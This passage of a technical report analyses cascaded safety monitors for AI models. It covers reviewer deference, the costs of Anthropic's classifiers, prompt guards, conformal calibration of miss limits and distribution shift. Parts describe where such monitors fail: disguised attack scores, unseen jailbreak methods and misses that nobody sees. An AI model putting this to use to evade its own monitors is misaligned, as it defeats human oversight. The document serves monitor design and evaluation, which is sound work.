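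People miss some rare targets because they answer too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people often knew a target was there but had already pressed the wrong key, and that they caught many of these mistakes when they could correct their last answer. A short delay before an approval takes effect might let a reviewer do the same. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* instead attributes much of the effect to lapses of attention, which the option to undo the last answer wouldn't fix.

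A cascade helps here because it raises the share of harmful items among those the reviewer sees. In the example of a million items, that share rose from one in a thousand to about four in five. By contrast, a programmer who has to approve every command sees almost no harmful ones.

When harmful items are rare, a company can plant some among the items its reviewers check. Airport scanners project fake weapons into images of real bags and give the screener immediate feedback after a correct detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Students looked for a T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 displays that contained a T, with feedback, raised the share of Ts the students found in the ordinary displays without noticeably increasing false alarms. When the students had to look for two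 kinds of target, however, detection improved mainly for the kind that appeared more often in the added displays. Planted requests about pathogens might therefore do little to help a reviewer spot cyberattacks.

### Deference to an earlier verdict

A reviewer who sees a machine's verdict may simply adopt it. In Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Diagnostic Imaging reported that wrong suggestions lowered accuracy among radiologists of every level of experience. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study of cancers that an AI had wrongly cleared. The median reader's catch rate for these cancers fell from 71% to 39%, and readers spent less time looking at them.

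Explanations don't necessarily protect against this. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with an AI assistant. When they saw the assistant's verdict with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse on the cases it got wrong than people with no help. Seeing all this also made them more likely to accept the verdict when it was right.

Deferring to an earlier stage can help a reviewer catch more. A tester who copied auto mode every time would have missed 11% of the dangerous commands instead of 86%. But a reviewer who only copies an earlier stage can't correct its mistakes, so the company wouldn't get the second opinion it was paying for.

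### Independent and informed second readers

Breast screening offers the largest body of evidence on whether a second reviewer should know the first one's verdict. In England, two specialists read each woman's mammograms, and a third reader or a group settles disagreements. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1.1 million women to compare second readers who could see the first verdict (informed) with those who couldn't (independent).

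| | Informed | Independent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Second reader recalls after the first recalls | 74.7% | 69.8% |
| Second reader recalls after the first clears | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Cancers caught, final decision | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| Women recalled, final decision | 4.16% | 3.96% |

The first two rows are estimates for women at their first screening. Informed readers agreed with a recall more often, so fewer doubtful cases went to the third reader. This led to about two extra recalls per thousand women, with no clear difference in cancers caught. Some of the extra recalls may come from differences between screening centres, because first readers, who saw no earlier verdict, also recalled slightly more women where the second reader was informed.

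Seeing the first verdict did more harm in a Dutch programme that Cooper and colleagues discuss, where either reader could have a woman recalled (the any-flag rule). Pairs who read independently caught 83.1% of cancers, compared with 75.5% when the second reader knew the first verdict, though the independent pairs also raised more false alarms (2.6% of women compared with 2.2%). Under the any-flag rule, a second reader helps only by recalling women the first reader cleared, so any tendency to defer to the first reader leads directly to missed cancers.

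In an AI monitoring cascade, a person who reviews the items the classifiers flagged and defers to them will release too few false alarms. This wastes the reviewer's effort but doesn't add misses. If the reviewer instead checks a sample of items the classifiers cleared, deferring to them hides the misses the check is meant to find.

### Letting an AI score decide how many people look

In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system first gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, with the AI's marks on suspicious areas to help them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

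Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. They followed 105,934 women for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after the last screening found nothing. Interval cancers are the closest available measure of how many cancers screening misses.

| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---:|---:|
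| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group did at least about as well on interval cancers, with 82 compared with 93 in the group screened without AI, but a difference this small could easily be chance. The statistical evidence for a higher catch rate is stronger. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a gain of 76, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within the next two years, though finding them early may still help the women concerned.

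According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The trial can't separate the effect of the triage from that of the marks.

In MASAI, a radiologist checked every woman's mammograms even when the AI score was low, so it isn't a cascade in this report's sense. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the version used in MASAI gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found in another group of women. Automatically clearing everyone in that group who scored below 10 would have missed the other 12.9%.

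*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial of another design, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's score. A high score sent the case to a group discussion even if both radiologists had cleared it. This also did better than conventional reading. A still larger trial of AI-aided screening, due to include nearly 700,000 women, began in England on 23 November 2026 (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

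### Earlier scores and the power to overturn

A second-stage classifier does better when it keeps the filter's score. A program can give that score a fixed weight, but nobody knows how much weight a human reviewer gives it. It seems safer to have the reviewer record a verdict before seeing the scores and let a program combine them afterwards. If the reviewer has already seen the scores, combining them with the verdict counts the same evidence twice. Screening software in England can already hide the first reader's opinion by showing the word "Entered" in its place. The reviewer should still see the whole exchange, because only the scores need to be hidden.

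Even if the scores are hidden, a reviewer at the end of a cascade knows that an earlier stage flagged every item in the queue. Mixing in some cleared items would make the reviewer's judgment more independent and help estimate how many targets the earlier stages missed. But it would also lower the base rate in the queue, which may bring back the misses that occur when targets are rare.

Whether the reviewer should be able to overturn a flag depends on how many correct flags the reviewer would release. If auto mode misses 11.0% of dangerous commands and a reviewer releases a share r of those it blocks, the miss rate becomes

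11.0% + 89.0% × r.

A reviewer who wrongly released one in twenty of the correctly flagged cases would raise the miss rate to 15.5%, and a reviewer who released one in ten would raise it to 19.9%. Forbidding overrides would avoid this, but when most flags are false alarms, it would leave many harmless users blocked.

A company can let a person overturn the classifier only when a mistake would do limited damage. Auto mode's classifier should never approve "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. For other serious cases, a company could borrow the English rule and send disagreements between reviewer and classifier to a third judge, so that one tired person can't release a dangerous item alone.

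Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. If auto mode keeps its power to block, that review can only reduce misses. The study's 0.6-point gain is a poor guide to the size of the reduction, because it comes from people clicking through routine prompts, and someone who checks one important change a day works under very different conditions.

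## What does each design cost to run?

A cascade saves money by running its expensive stages on only part of the traffic. If the first stage costs c₁ per item, the second costs c₂, and the first stage escalates a share e of all items, the average cost per item is

C = c₁ + e × c₂.

The cascade is cheaper than running the second stage on everything only if c₁ is less than (1 − e) × c₂. If a filter cost half as much as the second stage and escalated 60% of items, the average cost would be 1.1 times that of the second stage alone, so the company would save money by removing the filter. A joint model saves money by making several judgments in one run. The joint model for offensive posts, for example, took 40% less time than the three separate models.

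### Four versions of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's published figures for Constitutional Classifiers++ match the formula. After testing the exchange classifier, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade with a small exchange classifier as its first stage and a newer, larger one as its second. The first stage costs about a third as much per exchange as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the average cost is 0.333 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.433. The first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433 of this, or 77%, the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Its share is larger because it runs ten times as often as the second stage.

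The table compares the cascade with the two systems before it and the production system that followed.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
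| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Production system (probe, then classifier) | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The two-stage cascade costs 5.4 times less to run than the exchange classifier, mostly because its second stage uses a newer, cheaper classifier. That classifier alone cut costs by a factor of 3, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for everything else, including the cascade. The formula predicts a factor of 2.3 (1/0.433). Cunningham and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could come from rounding or from the overhead of running two models.

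The vulnerability rates are much less certain than the costs, because testers found so few vulnerabilities in any system. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000, a range that includes every rate in the table. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If all four systems were equally vulnerable, a split this favourable to the newer ones would occur about 4.5% of the time. That is moderate evidence of an improvement over the oldest system, although Anthropic also changed the test questions and rewards. The results don't support ranking the three newer systems. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found attacks on the two-stage cascade that worked across most questions, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

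Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and that the production system adds roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic. These percentages depend on the guarded model as well as the monitor, since the same classifier adds a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model. On its alignment blog, Anthropic put the cost of screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku at about 25%.

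### A first stage that is almost free

The first stage uses 77% of the cascade's compute, so Anthropic could save much more only by reducing that stage's share. The production system uses a probe for this stage, which reads activations that the guarded model computes anyway. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the computing requirements with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They count 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, so a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations (2 × 46 × 4,096) per token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

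With c₁ close to zero, the formula reduces to e × c₂. The production probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the average cost is 0.055, compared with 0.433 for the earlier cascade. That is a 7.9-fold reduction, in line with the roughly 8-fold figure Cunningham and colleagues report. Removing the cost of the first stage accounts for a factor of 4.3, and the lower escalation rate accounts for a further factor of 1.8.

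Nearly all the remaining cost comes from escalated exchanges, so a probe that escalates too readily is expensive even though running it costs almost nothing. In training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word wouldn't trigger a flag. On their fixed set of attacks, a cascade starting with a probe let fewer attacks through than the external classifier alone, at a hundredth of the cost. At the 5.5% escalation rate in production, the formula gives a smaller reduction in cost, about 18-fold.

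Using a probe requires access to the model's activations, and each new model needs its own probe. A company that monitors another company's model has to find another way to make its first stage cheap to run.

### Guards that run on ordinary processors

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* tests a three-stage guard that checks prompts before they reach a model. The first stage applies written rules. The second is a classifier that scores a prompt by its words and short character strings, and runs on an ordinary processor (CPU). The third is a small language model that runs on a graphics processor (GPU).

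The paper uses running times and cloud prices to estimate that the CPU classifier costs $2.77 per million prompts and the GPU model costs $6.80. These estimates assume that each machine handles one prompt at a time, which probably overstates what the GPU would cost in a busy service.

The CPU classifier escalates only prompts with uncertain scores, meaning those within δ of 0.5. For attacks similar to those in the training data, raising δ from 0.05 to 0.15 increased the average delay from 32.3 to 33.1 milliseconds and left the F-measure at 0.91. For attacks from unfamiliar sources, the same change increased the delay from 39.4 to 42.9 milliseconds, raised the F-measure from 0.478 to 0.573, and lowered the miss rate from about 69% to 60%.

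Without the GPU stage, the guard missed 2,307 of 3,196 unfamiliar attacks. Adding that stage caught only 397 of those, because the CPU classifier had confidently cleared the rest, which put them outside even the wider band. The GPU model alone missed 2.5% of the attacks, but it flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in the test, compared with 7 for the full guard.

Another experiment used prompts with deliberately garbled text and tried much wider bands. The miss rates below are calculated from the published precision and F-measure.

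| δ | Prompts escalated | Attacks missed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 3.6% | 79% |
| 0.15 | 11.3% | 72% |
| 0.25 | 20.0% | 65% |
| 0.35 | 34.4% | 51% |

Escalating nearly ten times as many prompts still left half the attacks undetected. The guard's F-measure on garbled text was 0.35 to 0.65 in this experiment, compared with 0.94 in the paper's main results. The difference may be because the classifier in this experiment had not trained on garbled text.

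The guard isn't always faster than a single model. On familiar attacks, it took 32.8 milliseconds per prompt with an F-measure of 0.911, while the GPU model alone took 24.3 milliseconds and reached 0.960. The written rules seem to be the main cause of the lower F-measure, because putting them in front of the CPU classifier reduced its score from 0.968 to 0.909.

### Choosing thresholds by cost

A designer who sets each threshold separately can easily overlook that the second stage receives the items the first stage found difficult. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, therefore model how the stages' confidences vary together. In their cascades, each language model answers a question if it is confident enough and otherwise passes it to a larger one. They choose the thresholds that minimise

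P(error) + λ × (average running cost),

where λ sets how much weight cost has relative to errors. To predict both terms, they estimate the distribution of each model's confidence and then link neighbouring models with a copula, a formula that combines separate distributions into a joint one. Their copula needs only one number for each pair of models, the strength of the link.

For example, suppose the first model escalates the 10% of questions it is least confident about. If the two models' confidences were independent, 10% of those escalated questions would also be among the 10% that the second model is least confident about. Under the copula with a rank correlation of 0.5, this share is 39%. A designer who assumed independence would therefore overestimate how much the second stage helps.

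For cascades of three or more models, this method improved the trade-off between errors and cost by 4.3% on average over Bayesian optimisation, a standard way of searching for good settings. With 30 or fewer labelled examples, the improvement was 10.2%. That could be useful in monitoring, where harmful examples are scarce. However, the tests used general benchmarks, and the objective counts all errors equally, while a monitoring company would have to weight misses and false alarms differently.

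Another option is to train the classifiers and the escalation rule together. When designers train them separately, each classifier learns from all the items, including many that it will never have to decide. Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, use a training objective that approximates the following loss for each item:

(1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right) + the cost of every stage used.

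Liu and colleagues proved that, given enough data, minimising their training objective gives the best possible balance of errors and cost. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, their three-stage cascade had an average loss of 0.197, the sum of a 16.3% error rate and a running cost of 0.034. Two methods that trained only the escalation rule had losses of 0.228 and 0.255 at similar running costs. Joint training with an ordinary objective gave a loss of 0.220, so the new objective accounts for much of the gain. They note that full joint training can take a lot of computing power. They didn't test the method on safety monitoring.

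A learned escalation rule can also fail when the traffic changes. The CPU-guard paper trained one on familiar attacks, where it escalated 1.1% of prompts and had an F-measure of 0.980, compared with 0.971 for a fixed band. On garbled text, it escalated 0.4% and its F-measure was 0.314, below the fixed band's 0.387. The rule had learned to accept the CPU classifier's confident answers, and many of those were wrong on garbled text.

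### Delay, errors and reviewers' time

Computing is often a small part of the total cost. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, add up everything in dollars:

running cost + λ_L × (seconds of delay) + λ_E × (1 if there is an error) + λ_A × (1 if the system hands the item to a person).

Each λ is the amount the organisation would pay to avoid one second of delay, one error or one handover. Monitoring needs two values of λ_E, one for misses and one for false alarms, because they do different kinds of damage.

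Even short delays can cost more than computing. At $10 a minute, the price in one of Zellinger and Thomson's comparisons, 50 milliseconds of waiting costs 0.8 cents, about 600 times what the CPU-guard paper estimates for checking one prompt with a 2-billion-parameter classifier. In a cascade, escalated items wait longest because they go through every stage. A company can hide some of the delay by checking a reply while the model is still writing it. It could also run all the stages at once, but would lose the savings from escalating only some items.

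The price of an error is harder to estimate. For a wrong medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson multiply a typical malpractice payment of $500,000 by the chance that an error leads to a claim, about 1 in 1,500, and get $333. This figure includes the cost to the doctor or insurer but leaves out most of the harm to patients. A company that priced a missed pathogen request by its own expected legal costs would underestimate the damage in the same way.

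Zellinger and Thomson found that a large model alone usually beat a cascade on difficult mathematics questions once an error cost as little as $0.10. The exception was a cascade starting with Llama 3.1 405B, and this cascade remained the better choice at error costs up to $10,000. Llama performed comparatively poorly alone, but its confidence was evidently a good guide to which questions to send to the next model. A company choosing a filter should therefore test how well the filter's scores identify items that need a closer look, as well as how often its verdicts are right.

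In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger and Liu (2025) let every model in a cascade decline to answer, not just the last one. The same questions tend to be difficult for small and large models, so running the larger model before declining is often a waste. On six benchmarks, this change cut running costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, but the system declined 4.1% more often. If every declined item goes to a person, the extra reviews could easily cost more than the change saves in computing.

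### The cheapest design at a given cost per miss

In the earlier example with two normally distributed scores, the second stage adds both scores, and the company accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless items. Suppose there are a million items, of which 1,000 are harmful. The first monitor is a probe that costs nothing to run, and the second costs $0.002 per item. Every design raises the same 9,990 false alarms, so for now only running costs and misses matter. The last three columns show the running cost plus the total cost of misses, for three different costs per miss.

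| Harmless items escalated | Running cost | Harmful items missed | Total at $5 per miss | Total at $100 per miss | Total at $1,000 per miss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | $200 | 355 | **$1,975** | $35,700 | $355,200 |
| 30% | $600 | 313 | $2,165 | **$31,900** | $313,600 |
| 100% | $2,000 | 308 | $3,540 | $32,800 | **$310,000** |

The best choice changes at the point where

cost per miss = extra running cost / extra harmful items caught.

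Raising the escalation rate from 10% to 30% costs $400 more and catches 42 more harmful items, so it is worthwhile if a miss costs more than about $10. Raising it from 30% to 100% costs another $1,400 and catches only 5 more, so it is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than about $280.

Both figures depend on the base rate. If only one item in 100,000 were harmful, each design would still cost about the same to run but would catch a hundredth as many harmful items, so the break-even points would rise to about $950 and $28,000. This is one reason a cascade can make sense in monitoring at error prices far above the ten cents that Zellinger and Thomson found for mathematics, where a model can get any question wrong.

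These totals assume that the second stage uses the first stage's score. If it ignores that score, escalating more items leads to more misses, as the earlier example showed. The 10% design is then the best of the three whatever a miss costs, because it has the fewest misses and is the cheapest to run.

Now suppose the company runs both monitors on everything and has a person check each flagged item before blocking it. A review costs $2, and wrongly blocking a harmless item costs $5. Reviewing about 10,700 flagged items costs $21,400, more than ten times as much as running the second monitor on all the traffic. If the reviewer releases 98% of the false alarms, the company avoids about $49,000 in wrongful blocks and saves about $27,600 after paying for the reviews.

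But if the reviewer also releases 5% of the harmful items that the monitors flagged, about 35 more are missed. Review is then worth paying for only if a miss costs less than about $800. If a tired reviewer releases 20%, the limit falls to about $200. Above the limit, blocking everything the monitors flag is cheaper, even though about 94% of the blocked items are harmless.

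## Can a chain be tuned to a guaranteed error limit?

The cost comparisons assumed that a company knows how its monitors' scores are distributed, but in practice it has only a limited number of labelled examples. Conformal calibration uses those examples to set a threshold that, on average, keeps the error rate on similar new items under a chosen limit. The method works with any monitor, however good its scores are. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits Vovk and collaborators with developing the theory over several decades.

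### Nineteen harmful requests

Suppose a company has 19 requests that it knows are harmful, and it wants to miss no more than 10% of harmful requests. It runs its monitor on all 19, and the three lowest scores are 0.08, 0.21 and 0.34. The company sets its threshold at 0.21 and flags any request that scores 0.21 or higher.

If the next harmful request comes from the same source as the 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses it only if it scores below 0.21, which puts it in one of the two lowest places. The chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10%.

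Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, give the general rule. If the monitor misses k of n harmful examples, the threshold is acceptable for a limit of ε when

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

The added 1 matters when there are few examples. With 20 examples, a company that matched the observed rate to the limit would allow two misses, but its expected miss rate on new requests would be 3/21, or 14%.

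The 10% is an average over all the sets of 19 requests that the company might have collected. For any one set, the true miss rate has a 42% chance of being above 10%. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which keeps the true rate under the limit with a chosen level of confidence. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) explains that this kind of guarantee requires a minimum number of examples.

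| Limit on misses | Harmful examples needed, on average | Harmful examples needed, with 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These minimums are enough only if the monitor flags every example. Even if the classifier blocked all 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's test of auto mode, the lowest limit anyone could guarantee would be 1.9% on average, or 5.6% with 95% confidence.

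### Which errors the limit covers

A limit on the overall error rate does very little to limit misses when harm is rare. If one item in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that clears everything has an error rate of only 0.1%, so it meets a 1% limit while missing every harmful item. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) therefore calibrates its monitor only on conversations in which someone tries to get past a model's safeguards, so that the limit applies to the share of attacks that succeed.

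Harmless examples are much easier to collect, but they can only be used to limit false alarms. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 legitimate emails to limit false alarms to 1% in three spam and phishing detectors. For one detector, GPT-4o, false alarms fell from 1.5% to 0.1%, but the miss rate rose from 11% to 44%. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores, so the closest available thresholds put false alarms either slightly over the 1% limit or far below it. Averaging three runs with some randomness produced 105 different scores and a miss rate of 27%. A language model used as a monitor could have the same problem if it rates danger in round numbers.

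A company can guarantee a limit on misses even with a poor monitor, but it pays for this in false alarms.

### Dividing the limit between stages

When each stage of a cascade is calibrated separately, the whole chain can exceed the limit set for each stage because the stages' misses can add up. Three stages with a 10% limit each could together miss up to 30% of harmful items.

The usual remedy is to split the error limit between the stages. For a 10% limit on a two-stage chain, each stage gets 5%. The total then can't exceed 10%, however the misses overlap. The table applies this to the earlier example of two independent, normally distributed scores, assuming plenty of labelled examples.

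| What the company calibrates | Harmful items missed | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each monitor, with a 10% limit | 19.0% | 5.6% |
| Each monitor, with a 5% limit | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| The lower of the two scores, with a 10% limit | 10.0% | 12.7% |
| The sum of the two scores, with a 10% limit | 10.0% | 6.1% |

Splitting the error budget across the monitors more than doubles the false alarms, because each monitor has to use a lower threshold. It also takes more data, since a 5% limit needs at least 19 harmful examples, compared with nine for a 10% limit.

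The third row treats the chain as a single monitor. A cascade with the same threshold at every stage blocks an item only if the item's lowest score reaches that threshold, so the company can record the lowest score for each harmful example and calibrate once. This helps little here because the monitors miss different items. If their scores were identical, a split budget would miss 5% of harmful items and flag 36% of harmless ones, while calibrating on the lowest score would miss the full 10% allowed and flag 24%.

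Adding the scores works much better than either method, as it did when the company fixed the false-alarm rate instead. Calibration only sets the threshold, so the company still gains from better scores.

### Calibrating on the worst stage

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) tested the worst-score method on a pipeline that finds names in news text, links each name to a database entry and decides what type of thing it refers to. Each stage scores how doubtful its answer is. Kotte took the highest of the three scores for each of 1,000 calibration texts and used these to set one threshold for the whole pipeline. A text counts as covered if no stage's score exceeds its threshold. The main target was 90% coverage.

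| Method | 80% target | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each stage calibrated separately | 65.7% | 86.5% | 90.8% |
| Split budget | 88.7% | 93.4% | 96.5% |
| PASC | 76.6% | 96.4% | 96.4% |

At the 90% target, PASC and the split budget both met the limit and separate calibration did not. PASC's coverage of 96.4% was oddly high, because Kotte's theorem puts its average coverage between 90% and 90.1%, provided that few texts have tied scores. PASC also covered 96.4% at the 95% target, which could mean that many texts were tied at the threshold. It fell short of the 80% target, though by an amount that could be due to chance.

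The 86.5% is also weak evidence for misses building up between stages. In one of Kotte's checks, the first stage alone covered only 86.0%, so it accounts for nearly all of the shortfall. When Kotte shuffled the calibration and test texts together, that stage averaged 90.2%, which suggests that the test texts were harder than the calibration texts.

A more basic problem is that the scores Kotte lists measure the pipeline's confidence in its answers, not whether they are right. The 96.4% is therefore the share of texts on which every stage was confident enough, and some of those confident answers could be wrong. A monitoring company would have to calibrate on items it knew to be harmful.

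All the uncovered texts were in the fifth that was hardest for the first stage. PASC covered 82% of that fifth, the split budget 67% and separate calibration 30%. An overall limit on misses could hide a similar pattern. A monitor that caught every cruder request but missed half of the most carefully disguised fifth would still meet a 10% limit.

### Counting each stage's share of the errors

*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the budget in a way that also shows where errors occur. In its cascade of three question-answering language models, each model returns its answer if it is confident enough and otherwise passes the question to a more expensive model.

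A stage's contribution to the chain's error rate is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly. If a stage answers 10 out of 100 questions and gets two wrong, its own error rate is 20%, but its contribution is 2%. Only one stage answers each question, so the contributions add up exactly to the chain's error rate, whether or not the models tend to make the same mistakes.

In monitoring, a stage's contribution would be the share of all harmful items that it clears, such as the 6.6 and 10.4 percentage points for the two stages of auto mode. The company has to use harmful items as the denominator because contributions measured as shares of all traffic could never add up to more than the base rate.

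Sun and colleagues first choose the thresholds and each stage's error budget, then test the finished cascade on new labelled questions. A stage that gives m wrong answers in a test of n questions passes if (m + 1)/(n + 1) is within its budget. If any stage fails, the system uses a fallback chosen in advance. Sun and colleagues prove that this procedure keeps the expected share of wrong answers accepted by the stages within the total budget if future questions resemble the test questions.

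The proof never counts a fallback answer as an error, even when the answer is wrong. A monitoring company could do the same only if its fallback blocked items, because any harmful items the fallback cleared would still be misses.

The experiments used a very loose total error limit of 45%. On the three question sets, the cascade accepted wrong answers to 16.7%, 23.7% and 35.0% of questions, compared with 18.0%, 25.3% and 37.0% for a version with a single check on the whole cascade. Each test had 300 questions, so the differences are only four to six questions. The middle model alone was cheaper and more accurate than the cascade on all three sets.

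When each stage has a separate budget, a cascade can fail its test even if the total is within the limit. On mathematics questions with a total budget of 25%, the three stages' test figures added up to only 18.2%. The cascade still failed because of a single wrong answer, which put the third stage's figure at 3.12%, over its budget of 3.07%. The third stage couldn't use the budget that the other stages had left over.

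### Shortlisting before deciding

The guarantees these methods give are of little use if a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, using language models that had to pick which of ten candidate summaries people preferred. With so many options, a model spreads its probability thinly, and higher confidence no longer reliably means fewer mistakes.

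The proposed method gives each model two steps. Conformal calibration first produces a shortlist that contains the summary people prefer at least 90% of the time. The model then picks the top candidate from the shortlist, but only if that candidate's lead over the next one is large enough to keep errors at this step under 10%. Otherwise, the summaries go to the next model in the cascade. The target is 81% agreement with people (0.9 × 0.9) among the cases the cascade decides.

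Li and colleagues randomly split their data 1,000 times, each time calibrating on one half and testing on the other. They wanted the cascade to reach 81% agreement in at least 90% of these trials.

| Cascades in which each model | Trials that met the target | Cases decided |
|---|---:|---:|
| Picks directly | 63.5–68.3% | 57–63% |
| Shortlists, then picks | 91.4–94.2% | 74–81% |

Two large models tested alone, also picking directly, met the target in 72.6% and 76.4% of trials. Using more models therefore didn't fix the unreliable confidence scores. The combined guarantee rests on the extra assumption that the shortlist is no less likely to contain the right answer when the model is confident. Li and colleagues checked this on their data but can't prove it in general.

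This problem wouldn't affect a monitor that only decides between "harmful" and "harmless", but it might affect one that sorts requests into many categories of threat, and a shortlist could help there. Even with shortlists, up to a quarter of cases remained undecided. In monitoring, the company would have to block those items, clear them or send them to a person, and the 81% doesn't measure how well that would work.

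### When the traffic changes

All these guarantees assume that new items resemble the calibration examples. Bista and colleagues calibrated one detector on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another. With a limit of 1%, its false-alarm rate was 2.1%. They note that the rate can exceed the limit by as much as the total variation distance between the two sources, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under one source and its probability under the other. With a distance of 0.02, a detector with a 1% limit could have a false-alarm rate as high as 3%.

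Larger failures are possible. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold raised no false alarms on 192 calibration replies for each of two models. When the requests and source documents took a new form, it flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's.

Recalibrating a monitor can restore the limit on false alarms, but the monitor may then miss more. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts from one collection flagged 2.0–3.6% from another. After recalibration to 1% on the second collection, the public version of OpenAI's safety reasoner let through 270 of 344 test requests, up from 162. Changing the monitor's model or instructions can also change its scores, so any such change requires a new calibration.

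Attackers are a harder problem because they change the traffic on purpose. Conf-Guard's guarantee holds even if an attacker adapts during a conversation, as long as the whole conversation resembles those in the calibration set. That condition could hold if future attackers came from the same pool as the testers the company hired, but it fails once attackers find and share a method that the testers never tried. In the earlier example where attackers disguise the first of two scores, a sum calibrated to miss 10% would miss 55%.

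One response is to include stronger attacks in the calibration set. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) found that calibrating on altered inputs can keep coverage near its target over a range of attack strengths. This helps only against attacks within that range.

Another option is to watch for attacks that match nothing in the calibration set. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, compare the last ten attack prompts with each known attack method and raise an alarm if none fits for three steps in a row. This detected 45.8% of new methods, and a version that used the whole history detected 64.8%. Adding either version to two existing defences escalated 7 to 10 percentage points more of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But the test runs on a stream containing only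 attacks, so a company would first have to separate attacks from ordinary traffic.

A company could also keep adjusting its threshold as it finds errors. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal decision theory, a method of this kind that limits the long-run error rate without assuming that the traffic stays the same. This method could work for false alarms, because reviewers see them. But nobody sees most misses, so a threshold that adjusts only to known errors would drift towards clearing more traffic.

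## How can misses that nobody saw be measured?

A company can count the harmful items it blocked, but its miss rate also depends on how many it cleared. Those are mixed in its logs with far more harmless items, too many to read. The company can instead estimate its misses from a sample of cleared items, from harmful items it plants itself, or from the overlap between what two monitors catch.

### How a poor filter can report high recall

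Suppose a million items include 1,000 harmful ones. The filter flags 300 of these, and the second-stage classifier flags 285 of the 300. Under selective verification, staff learn the truth only about items the filter flagged.

| Harmful items | Number | Known to the company |
|---|---:|---:|
| Filter cleared them | 700 | 0 |
| Filter flagged them, classifier cleared them | 15 | 15 |
| Both flagged them | 285 | 285 |

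The company knows of 300 harmful items and blocked 285, so it may report a recall of 95%. True recall is 28.5%. A worse filter could raise reported recall. If the filter flagged only the 100 most blatant items and the classifier caught 99 of them, reported recall would rise to 99% while true recall fell to 9.9%.

### The correction from medical testing

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. People with a worrying test result usually get a biopsy or some other definitive check, but most people with a normal result don't. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

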